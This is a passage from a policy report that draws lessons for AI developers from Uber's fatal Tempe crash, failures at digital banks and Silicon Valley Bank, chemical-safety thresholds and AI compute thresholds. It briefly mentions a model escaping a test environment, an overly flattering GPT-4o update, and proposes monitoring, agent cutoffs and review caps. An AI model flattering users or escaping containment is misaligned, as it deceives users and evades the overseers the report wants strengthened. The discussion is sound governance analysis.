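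By then, Uber was already reforming its governance. Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and Uber had asked the former attorney general Eric Holder to investigate. In June 2017 the board adopted all the recommendations of Holder and his colleague Tammy Albarrán. These included appointing an independent chair and more independent directors, strengthening the audit committee, tracking complaints better, reducing Kalanick's power, and dropping slogans such as "Always Be Hustlin'" from the company's official values.

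These reforms were sensible and would have been familiar to most large banks. But they dealt mainly with how Uber treated its employees and who supervised its executives. They did not cover the testing of self-driving cars, which Uber's engineers made more dangerous within a few months.

### The crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

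The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. It also couldn't account for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, engineers had programmed it to wait one second before doing so, and not to brake hard at all if that could only make a crash less severe. They relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

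The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's own crossing, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors. But Uber had removed or neglected three safeguards that might have saved her:

- **The car's own brakes.** The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's. A British research company later repeated the conditions with a standard Volvo and a crash dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.
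- **A second operator.** Until about five months before the crash, two people rode in each car. Uber cut this to one so that it could test more cars. General Motors' Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).
- **Checks on operators.** Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Over 11 months, the few checks they made caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones.

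The operator in Tempe spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. If a second person had looked away just as often, but at unrelated times, both would have been looking away at the same time for only about a ninth of the trip. The overlap might have been even smaller, because the operator would have found it harder to watch television next to a colleague.

Each decision made sense to the people making it, but nobody was responsible for considering the decisions together. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who was responsible for getting cars onto the road, was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

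Uber already knew that pedestrians might cross illegally. It trained operators for this on a closed course with motorized pedestrian dummies, but it never required its software to account for it. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed Uber executives and lawyers warning that the cars were having too many accidents. He recommended going back to two operators and testing far fewer cars, according to The Information, which published the email that December.

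A bank-style risk function would have had a good chance of preventing this death. Its staff could have checked whether each change made an accident more likely, as nuclear plants do. Removing an operator and disabling the brakes both obviously did. Miller's email would have gone to someone whose job was to act on it. Arizona could also have checked the changes, but it let companies test cars without applying for permission as long as someone was inside.

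Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put a second operator back in each car. It also turned the Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on, after changing the frequency of Uber's radar to prevent interference. New cameras alerted a supervisor whenever an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software braked more than four seconds before impact.

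Uber also created a safety department, hired experienced people to lead it and made it independent of the engineers developing the cars. The NTSB thought these organizational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. There is little evidence of whether they did, because Uber expected the full safety system to take four to five years to put in place and sold the self-driving unit after two.

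### Why Tempe matters most for AI

Uber's crash in Tempe is the closest of these cases to an AI developer's situation, because engineers were testing a new system in public and knew it would sometimes fail. Like many AI developers, they relied on a person to catch the failures. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very bad at this and get worse as the system improves, because they stop expecting it to fail. An engineer who has approved 500 harmless actions by an AI agent probably won't read the next one very carefully.

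The comparison with Uber has limits. A car can hit only the people near it, and the crash made it unmistakable to Uber that its safeguards had failed. An AI developer may get no such clear sign of failure, so it has even more reason to build the safety function before it needs one.

### Fraud and neglect

Holmes and Bankman-Fried deceived people who relied on them, whereas the managers of Uber's test cars mostly failed to think hard enough. A safety function works best against neglect, because the people it supervises don't want an accident either. They may resent the delay, but they will usually answer good questions honestly. A fix as simple as changing a radar frequency can then remove a serious danger.

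People committing fraud lie, choose weak auditors, hide rooms from inspectors and pay employees to keep quiet. Controls can still expose them, but only if the company can't withdraw the checker's access and the founder can't fire the checker. Laboratory inspectors and outside custodians meet both conditions, while an in-house risk chief meets them only partly. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps, since insiders at both Theranos and FTX noticed problems long before either company collapsed.

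Neglect can lead to concealment. Uber's security team made an ordinary mistake with its cloud storage, and the cover-up came later, when disclosure would have been embarrassing. An AI developer could likewise cover up a model's escape from a test or the theft of its weights. It should therefore decide in advance who will report such incidents, and exclude anyone who might have caused them.

Most known failures at AI developers look more like the neglect behind Uber's Tempe crash than the fraud at FTX. For example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and that didn't require anyone to lie. If neglect is the main problem, internal risk functions are worth more than Theranos and FTX alone would suggest.

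### Two objections

These companies are in the report because they failed, and nobody has counted the startups that had weak controls and did fine. The cases are therefore poor evidence about how often weak controls lead to disaster. More than 300 startups had reached a valuation of $1 billion when Pollman wrote. Suppose 250 of them had weak boards and 50 had strong ones, and that disaster struck five of the first group and one of the second. Five of the six disasters would involve weak boards, but the risk would be 2% in both groups.

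The cases are better evidence of how a missing control leads to harm. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could test the missing controls directly by driving a standard Volvo at a dummy and running the new software in a simulation. Comparing LedgerX with the rest of FTX provides weaker evidence, but the businesses at least had the same owner. Digital banks are a fairer sample because they grew quickly under supervision and some succeeded.

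Wells Fargo, by contrast, had a chief risk officer, internal auditors, board committees and OCC examiners, yet employees trying to meet aggressive sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The OCC admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known by early 2010 of 700 internal complaints about sales practices and had not followed up properly. Enron also had a chief risk officer and an audit committee with impressive members. The three lines model didn't save these companies, so it may not have saved Theranos either.

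Reporting lines are part of the explanation. A 2017 investigation for Wells Fargo's independent directors found that the retail bank's risk officer answered mainly to the head of the retail bank, who set the sales targets. The central risk function had little authority over that division. Wells Fargo later moved its risk staff under central control, much as Uber took its safety team out of the operations department after Tempe. Both companies had let the people pursuing growth supervise the people who were supposed to restrain them, even though Wells Fargo had a full set of risk-control structures and Uber had almost none.

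## How digital banks fared under banking rules

Starling, Monzo, N26 and Revolut started in the 2010s as technology companies offering bank accounts or payment cards through a phone app. They won customers by letting people sign up in minutes. But a company that takes deposits needs a banking license, so they had to build risk functions, internal audit and proper boards while they were still growing fast. Regulators later fined or restricted Starling, Monzo and N26, and made Revolut wait five years for a full UK license.

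### Starting with £50,000

A new British bank can get its license and open on a very small scale while it finishes setting up, in an optional stage called mobilization. During this stage it may hold no more than £50,000 of deposits in total, according to the Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks' financial safety. Having the license makes it easier to raise money, hire people and sign contracts with suppliers.

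To enter mobilization, a bank needs a complete business plan, enough capital, a chair, a chief executive and usually a finance chief. Its risk framework should be nearly final, but it can still have only an outline of its computer systems. To leave, it has to finish everything, including the risk, compliance and internal audit functions. The regulators list the exit conditions in the bank's authorization letter, read its board papers every month, and usually take at least three months to check the evidence that it has met the conditions. The stage should last no more than a year, and a bank that can't finish may lose its license.

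Recognise Bank, which lends to small businesses, went through this process much as intended. It left mobilization in 2021, after what it called a "three-year journey" to build the bank, according to Financial Reporter's *Recognise Bank receives full authorisation without restrictions*. By then it had raised £54 million and was about to launch savings accounts, according to MoneyAge's *Recognise Bank confirms removal of deposit restrictions by PRA*. It doesn't appear to have had a major fine since. But Recognise had an easier job than the famous digital banks, because a small business lender is much less useful to money launderers than a bank that opens current accounts for millions of strangers.

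An unfit bank can also get through mobilization. In one enforcement notice, the PRA found that a bank had too little capital when it left mobilization and had repeatedly misled the regulator about the shortfall.

Once a bank leaves mobilization, there is normally no fixed limit on how fast it can grow. The Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)* says the bank's controls have to "evolve commensurately" with the business. Controls at both Starling and Monzo failed to keep up with the banks' growth.

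### Starling's forgotten limit

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In November 2018, its internal auditors found significant gaps in its defenses against financial crime. The FCA, the British conduct regulator, criticized Starling in its *Final Notice* (2024) for not adequately passing these findings on to its board or to the regulator.

In September 2021 Starling agreed, at the FCA's request, to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers until it had better controls. It then opened 54,359 such accounts, including some for 294 people it had previously removed as customers over financial crime concerns.

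A consultancy that Starling hired to investigate found that nobody had told the engineers about the limit, although they had to change the software to enforce it. Internal audit didn't know about it until late 2022. Senior managers disagreed about which of them was responsible. Some reports to committees dealt with getting the limit reduced or removed, not with whether the bank was keeping to it.

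Starling had all three lines of the three lines model, and the consultancy judged all three inadequate. But the second line began a review after the 294 accounts came to light, and by December 2022 it had found thousands of breaches. Starling started daily checks the next month and had automated them by the end of May 2023. The number of breaches then fell sharply, though Starling didn't have a month without one until April 2024.

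The second line also found a much older fault. Banks must check their customers against a government list of people under financial sanctions, but since July 2017 Starling's software had checked them against only the 39 people on the list, out of 3,088, who had UK citizenship or residency. In January 2023, the reviewers noticed that the system had produced no alerts about individual customers for seven months. Starling had no procedure for testing it, and at least one person under sanctions had opened an account. An AI developer whose monitoring system never raises an alarm should also be suspicious, and should test it with a few cases it ought to catch.

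The FCA fined Starling £29 million, after a discount for settling. It estimated that Starling had earned only £900,000 from the customers it should have turned away. Disorganization therefore explains the breaches much better than greed does. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologized.

### Monzo's famous addresses

Monzo got its full license in 2017, after an outside consultant found its money-laundering controls adequate for a bank of its size. Monzo had 590,000 customers by February 2018 and 5.8 million four years later.

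The FCA warned Monzo in December 2017 that it wasn't finding out what customers planned to do with their accounts. Monzo's own compliance staff made the same point in 2018 and 2019. But Monzo wanted people to sign up with as little "friction" as possible, and it expected to catch criminals afterwards by watching their transactions. Those later checks depended on information Monzo hadn't asked for at sign-up. A sudden payment of £8,000 might be normal for a builder but very odd for a student.

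In early 2019 Monzo stopped checking customers' addresses because it had decided that a failed check was not a reliable sign of criminality. Customers could then give their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025).

Monzo accepted a limit on high-risk customers in August 2020, a year before Starling did. By June 2022, Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the limit. After the first breach, it told the FCA that it had found no systemic problem and was confident in its controls, but more breaches followed. A law firm hired by Monzo found that key employees hadn't known about the limit, including some who were supposed to test whether the bank was obeying it, and Starling made almost exactly the same mistake.

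The FCA fined Monzo £21 million in July 2025. Under its usual formula, based on revenue from the affected accounts, the penalty for breaching the limit would have been only about £800,000. The FCA added £10 million because firms might otherwise conclude that growth was worth the risk of a fine. It admitted that it is "generally reliant on firms" to police such limits themselves, so breaches are likely to go undetected if they don't.

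The FCA removed the limit in stages, with more care than Monzo had taken in adopting it. In December 2021 it let Monzo use an improved risk assessment tool on half of new personal applications, and in June 2023 it extended this to all of them. It lifted the remaining restrictions in February 2025. Software engineers release risky changes in a similar way, starting with a fraction of users.

### A cap on N26's growth

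In October 2021 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, ordered the Berlin bank N26 to take on no more than 50,000 new customers a month. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributed the bank's weak risk management to its growth. BaFin expected slower growth to free people and money for checking customers and reporting suspicious payments. It also capped the bank's mortgage lending at €500 million and appointed a special commissioner to report on the bank's progress.

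N26 was under a growth cap, a limit on expansion that a regulator loosens as a company's controls improve. The cap was much easier to check than the British limits because N26 only had to count new customers, while Starling had to identify high-risk customers under 20 separate definitions.

The cap stalled N26's growth for two and a half years, and the bank spent more than €100 million on compliance in the last two, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024). BaFin raised the cap to 60,000 in December 2023, after the first improvements, as Aussiedlerbote's *Germany's financial regulator Bafin lifts growth limitations for N26* reports. Sikder's *BaFin Lifts Cap on New Customer Onboarding for Digital Bank N26* (2024) reports that BaFin removed the cap on June 1, 2024, shortly after a €9.2 million fine for late money-laundering reports. N26 was soon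 signing up more than 200,000 customers a month and posted its first quarterly profit, according to Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26*.

That looked like a success until December 2025, when BaFin imposed new restrictions and appointed another monitor. N26 had by then spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). A special audit in 2024, the year the cap ended, had found "serious deficiencies" in risk management, complaint handling and the organization of lending. BaFin banned the bank from making new mortgage loans in the Netherlands, according to O'Donoghue's *N26 blocked from issuing mortgages in the Netherlands over AML concerns*.

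The first cap mainly concerned computer systems, outsourcing and money laundering, and the new problems were largely in other areas. N26 may have improved what BaFin was watching and neglected the rest. A company can also outgrow its controls a second time. N26's chief executive, who took over in April 2026, wants to double its roughly six million revenue-generating customers by 2030 (Hesse (2026), in *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden*).

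### Revolut's long wait

Revolut applied for a UK banking license in 2021, got a restricted one in July 2024, and got the full license on March 11, 2026. The restricted period, called mobilization, lasted nearly 20 months, when the normal maximum is 12. Regulators had worried that Revolut's risk controls weren't keeping up with its growth, according to MPA's *Revolut secures full UK banking licence in major push into retail market*.

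Revolut kept growing during mobilization. It had just over nine million UK customers when it entered (Revolut, 2024) and 13 million when it left (Revolut, 2026), and investors had recently valued it at $75 billion (Coulter, 2026). The £50,000 limit applied only to the new bank. Revolut already ran a UK business as an e-money firm, which can hold customers' money and make payments but can't lend that money out. Mobilization kept Revolut out of large-scale UK lending, but it didn't restrain the business that had worried the regulators.

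Even the full license came with further checks. Revolut put only a small group of new customers into the bank at first, and by August it had started moving existing ones (Walker, 2026, *Revolut switches customers to bank accounts*). It launched personal loans in October (Norman, 2026, *Revolut to take fight to high street banks with UK personal loans*). At about the time the PRA granted the license, it also ordered an outside review of how Revolut approves new products, according to Colliander (2026, *Bank of England granskar Revolut*), citing the Financial Times. The regulator evidently thought that a company that launches products quickly needs its launch process examined as well as each product.

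In September 2026, American regulators approved a full-service national bank for Revolut but required separate approval for each of four product lines. Advisers said this condition was unlike those in other approvals (Lucy, 2026, *Revolut wins US charter with limits on four products*).

### Did the rules stop innovation?

Banking rules mostly did not slow digital banks down. Monzo more than doubled its customers, from 5.8 million to over 12 million, in the last three years of its regulatory limit. The FCA praised digital banks for finding faster ways to verify identity, even in the notices fining them. The rules did delay some products, most obviously Revolut's UK loans.

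The blanket cap seems to have slowed growth more than the targeted limits did. N26 grew from 3.7 million revenue-generating customers in 2021 to only 4.8 million in 2025, according to Banking Dive, although the cap had ended more than a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the two banks worked in different markets. It also leaves out the startups that gave up on becoming banks because the rules looked too expensive, which no one can count.

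### Did they prevent harm?

The fines came too late to prevent the failures they punished. The FCA fined Monzo in 2025 for weaknesses it had pointed out in 2017. The Starling investigation took 14 months, which the FCA considered fast compared with the average of 42 months for cases closed in 2023/24. At its recent pace, Google DeepMind would release about 100 models in 42 months.

Supervision did more good than the fines that followed it. In August 2018 Monzo ran a sample of nearly 70,000 customers through a shared fraud database, and almost 9% matched. Monzo later acknowledged that joining the database would have stopped it from opening many bad accounts. Its board approved membership in March 2020, and the checks began that July, just after the FCA raised concerns about how Monzo took on customers. In a later clean-up, Monzo reviewed 217,000 customers and dropped 44,163. The limits presumably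 kept out some criminals too, but the FCA didn't estimate in its notices how many, or how much money laundering took place.

These four banks are not a representative sample. Forvis Mazars' *PRA's approach to supervision of new and growing banks* reports that the PRA authorized 22 new UK banks between 2013 and about 2020, and most of them are much less well known. Established banks have also had weak financial crime controls. Monzo's fine was the tenth that the FCA had imposed on a bank for such weaknesses in four years, and its notice cites earlier cases against Barclays and Deutsche Bank. The evidence shows that a startup can have the whole governance structure and a written warning from its regulator, yet fail to tell its engineers about the warning, but it doesn't show that startups are worse at bank governance than established banks.

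### Caps for an AI developer

An AI developer's version of mobilization would begin when the developer has a model much more capable than its last one. The developer could let a small number of people use the model while it finished the safeguards, and expand access only after someone independent had confirmed that the safeguards worked. The limit could also apply to what the model may do unsupervised, or to the next training run.

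| Limit | Control that must work before it loosens |
|---|---|
| No more than 10,000 users | Monitoring catches 95% of the misuse attempts that testers plant |
| Agents need a person's approval to make payments or contact outside systems | An automatic cutoff stops a misbehaving agent in repeated trials |
| No training run with more than twice the computing power of the last | Hired attackers fail to steal the model's weights or break out of the test environment |

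A growth cap could then tie expansion to the number of people available to deal with problems. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags one in every 1,000 agent tasks for human review, and 20 reviewers can each examine 50 tasks a day. They can handle 1,000 flagged tasks a day, so the company should run no more than a million tasks in that time. To run two million, it would have to hire 20 more reviewers or build a monitor that raises fewer false alarms.

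The company could cheat, or fool itself, by making the monitor less sensitive or the reviewers quicker. Monzo's staff left 45% of alerts "undecided" in the first half of 2019. An outside reviewer examined 30 alerts that Monzo had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome of 14. Whoever sets the cap would need to check the quality of the reviews as well as the number of reviewers.

User caps also work best when harm grows with the number of users, as it roughly does with money laundering and bad medical advice. They do much less to stop someone from making a pathogen, which might take only one customer, or stealing model weights, which takes none. Limits on autonomy and training scale matter more for those dangers. A cap on one new model would achieve little if the developer could put the same abilities into an older, uncapped product, much as Revolut kept growing through its e-money business.

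The biggest obstacle to capping AI developers' growth in the same way is legal. BaFin could cap N26 because N26 can't operate as a bank without a license. Starling and Monzo formally volunteered for their limits, but the FCA had asked them to, and it can impose such limits on a firm that refuses. Most AI developers need no license to train or release a model, so nobody has similar power to back up a request. A developer could still cap itself and publish the conditions for expanding, but its engineers, at least, would have to know about the cap.

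## Setting thresholds by size, revenue or hazard

A law that capped AI developers' growth, or made them appoint a chief risk officer, would have to define which developers it covers. Regulators usually start from proportionality, the principle that governance duties should grow with an organization's size, complexity or hazard. Hardly anyone objects to this, since a 12-person startup with a homework app doesn't need an audit committee. But the public cares about hazard, and regulators find size much easier to measure. For example, a bank reports its total assets every quarter, but its accounts don't show how likely it is to collapse.

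### From 38 banks to eight

The OCC's heightened standards, which set out the three lines model for large banks, apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). If banks with the same parent company are counted as one, the number would fall from 31 to five.

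The OCC argues that the standards are so prescriptive that the burden may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. Other banks could design risk governance systems that suit them, and their boards would have more time for strategy and major risks. Examiners could concentrate on the biggest banks and on material financial risks, as they are also supposed to do under the August 2026 rule on bank examinations. The OCC still expects the excluded banks to have robust risk governance.

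PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025) reports that the notice estimates the paperwork at 3,776 hours per covered bank, or about two people working full time for a year. That is a small burden for a bank with $50 billion in assets, but the estimate covers record-keeping and leaves out most of the cost of a risk department.

The OCC first considered a threshold of $500 billion, then chose $700 billion, mainly to match a recent capital rule for the largest banking groups. Matching thresholds make the rules simpler, but they don't show how big a bank has to be before it needs an independent risk function.

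The OCC would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are highly complex or unusually risky, but it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances." This power works only if someone at the OCC notices that a smaller bank has become dangerous, and examiners are paying less attention to how such banks manage risk.

Excluded banks would still face other rules. Many Federal Reserve requirements start at $100 billion in assets (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*). But the Federal Reserve's guidance on risk management is less prescriptive than the OCC's and applies only to a national bank's parent company (Sullivan & Cromwell, *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Application of Heightened Standards Guidelines*, 2025).

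The OCC does not appear to have finalized the change. Its *2026 bulletins* (2026) list, which runs to December 2, includes no final rule on the threshold, so the $50 billion figure still stands. In March the OCC scrapped related guidelines that told large banks to plan how they would recover from severe stress. OCC head Jonathan Gould said those guidelines "distract from the real work of running a safe and sound institution," the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

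### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules

Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure is a good reason to worry about high thresholds. The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, sorts banks by size, as the OCC does. SVB's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on March 10, 2023, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. Technology companies had deposited far more than the government insured, and SVB had put much of the money into long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on March 9, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

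Until 2018, the Federal Reserve supervised banks more closely once they reached $50 billion in assets. That year it raised the threshold to $100 billion, after Congress loosened the law. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that this change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. While the bank was in the lighter tier, it had a team of about eight supervisors, whose scheduled hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020.

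SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021. The test uses average assets, which lag behind current assets when a bank is growing fast. For example, a bank that ends four consecutive quarters with $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion and $120 billion has an average of $90 billion, so it is still below the threshold under the test even though its current assets are 20% above it.

SVB then had time to adjust, as its first stress test by supervisors would not have come until 2024, more than two years after it crossed the threshold. The OCC's proposal would also give a bank that newly reaches $700 billion a transition period of 18 months. In that time, a bank growing at 50% a year would become 84% larger. If an AI developer's revenue kept growing twelvefold a year, as Anthropic's recently did, that revenue would be about 40 times larger.

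SVB's risk management wasn't good enough even for a $50 billion bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In early 2022 the bank and its supervisors concluded that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a large bank. The officer left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function. Supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation but decided not to because SVB was looking for a replacement.

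Slow supervision was to blame as well as the thresholds. After SVB moved up a tier, a team of about 20 supervisors found basic weaknesses within months, but they did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They also took more than seven months to prepare an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before receiving it. By then it had 31 unresolved safety warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

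The lighter rules did affect liquidity, a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Under the rules before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to address the shortfall. But according to the Federal Reserve, SVB would have passed the reduced liquidity test that was due to apply to it in late 2023, so a shorter transition period would not have exposed this problem. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and only about six weeks.

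The OCC asked in its notice whether to exempt large banks from the heightened standards as long as they are well capitalized and well managed. Those criteria seem to track danger more closely than size does, but SVB might have kept such an exemption until less than seven months before it failed, because supervisors rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 through 2021.

### Ten tonnes of chlorine

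Under the EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents, an operator's duties depend mostly on how much of a dangerous substance is on the site, not on the size of the company. For chlorine, the first threshold is 10 tonnes. An operator that reaches it must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator also needs a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan.

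The directive covers a water company with 15 employees and 12 tonnes of chlorine, but not a supermarket chain with 50,000 employees and no chlorine. It also adds up substances with similar dangers. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine is at 60% of the first threshold. If it also holds 25 tonnes of ammonia, half of ammonia's first threshold of 50 tonnes, the total is 110% and the rules apply, even though neither substance would have triggered them alone.

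Companies can avoid the rules by keeping less chlorine on site, but then a leak would also do less harm. A revenue threshold doesn't have this advantage, because a developer that stays below it by giving its model away may make the model more dangerous.

The chemical rules work because people already know what chlorine does and can measure how much of it a site holds. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a test of how much it helps with tasks such as making a pathogen or hacking a power company. Developers' own safety frameworks use tests like this. But a regulator can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a poor test may miss an ability that users later find. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a quantity they can measure in advance.

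### What AI laws count

Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as the measure for thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

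SB 53 adds a revenue test. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. But only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and only they face the law's fines. Like SVB's average assets, the previous year's revenue lags behind a company's growth. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3.6 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

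New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same two numbers as California's law. The version the legislature first passed had no revenue test and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original test was probably better for this purpose, because a company can spend heavily on a dangerous model before it sells anything.

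The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, much as the OCC can apply its standards to a smaller bank.

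The EU gives small firms some relief, mainly simpler ways to comply and more lenient treatment, but does not exempt them from the systemic-risk duties. Its usual definition of a small or medium-sized firm requires fewer than 250 employees and either annual sales of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Since a firm has to meet only one of the two financial tests, a developer with 150 employees, €1 billion in the bank and almost no sales could qualify.

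### Three invented developers

Three made-up companies show how these tests can go wrong:

- **BigLab** has 6,000 employees and $20 billion in revenue. It used 5 × 10^26 operations to train one of the world's best models.
- **TinyLab** has 150 employees, $10 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors. It trained very efficiently, with 6 × 10^25 operations, and its model is almost as good as BigLab's at finding ways into computer networks.
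- **OldCo** is a software company with 20,000 employees and $8 billion in revenue. It used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, rather wastefully, to train a customer service model that is no help to a hacker.

| Test | BigLab | TinyLab | OldCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| California and New York | Full duties | Missed | Full duties |
| EU compute presumption | Covered | Covered, with some relief | Covered, but can contest it |
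| Dangerous hacking ability, if tests find it | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Every test covers BigLab, so most of the argument should be about OldCo and TinyLab. California and New York get both wrong. OldCo has to publish a framework for catastrophic risks that its model doesn't pose, while TinyLab has no duties under either law's frontier rules. Dropping the revenue test wouldn't bring TinyLab under those rules, because it is also below the compute threshold. At the chip prices above, TinyLab's training run cost about $83 million, which its investors could easily afford.

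If TinyLab had used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer in California, but not a large one. It would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for preventing them.

The EU handles TinyLab best, provided that the company offers its model in Europe. It wrongly includes OldCo, which costs OldCo some money and takes some of the Commission's time, but missing TinyLab would be a much worse error. The White House accord has no threshold and applies only to the six companies that signed it, so it would miss TinyLab however dangerous the model became.

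TinyLab is a realistic example. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at a reported $32 billion. It had a few dozen employees and no product. A company like that could produce a frontier model in a single training run while it still had no revenue.

### When the numbers go out of date

Inflation slowly pushes more banks over a fixed asset threshold, including banks that are no riskier than before. The OCC has asked whether it should adjust its threshold for inflation or economic growth. Compute thresholds also go out of date, but much faster and in two directions.

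Compute thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be from five to 14. At the eight-month rate, a model worth regulating that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25. A few months after that, an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

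In December 2024, for example, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3, a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. V3 used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A month after V3's release, DeepSeek used it to build R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests.

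Developers are also spending more on training, so models that are no longer near the frontier exceed the threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. Raising the threshold would exempt the harmless ones, but it would also exempt more efficient models that may be as dangerous as BigLab's, so no single compute threshold can fix both problems.

A better rule would probably use compute only to decide whose models to test. Any developer planning a run above 10^25 operations could notify a regulator and agree to a standard set of tests for dangerous abilities. OldCo would take the tests, pass and have few further duties. TinyLab would fail and need much the same safeguards as BigLab, though it could hire an outside auditor instead of building a department. The regulator would also need the power to require tests of models below the threshold, and enough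 staff to look for them.

Someone would have to keep updating both the threshold and the tests. The European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new act of Parliament, and the AI Act requires it to take better algorithms and hardware into account. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by nearly two-thirds between one recommendation and the next.

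## Nonprofit, capped-profit and public benefit forms

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to bind themselves by choosing corporate forms that let their directors put other goals ahead of profit. If those forms work, a developer might need fewer of the risk controls that banks use, because its board would already want to hold back a dangerous model. But the board would still need to find out what is happening inside the company and be able to enforce its decisions.

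### Whom directors serve, and who can sue

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, whose law offers three main options:

| Form | Whose interests directors serve | Who can sue if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Nonprofit | The charitable mission | Mainly the state attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people the company materially affects and a stated public purpose, in balance | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |

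Suppose tests on a new model look worrying, and three more months of work would cost $300 million in sales. Directors of an ordinary company can approve the delay, because a disaster would hurt shareholders too and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. Their decision is legally vulnerable only if they admit that the delay will never benefit shareholders and that they are approving it solely to protect other people. Directors of a public benefit corporation can admit this, and directors of a nonprofit may be obliged to order the delay. The special forms therefore matter mostly when a delay would not benefit shareholders even in the long run, and an ordinary board can't claim that the law forced it to release a dangerous model.

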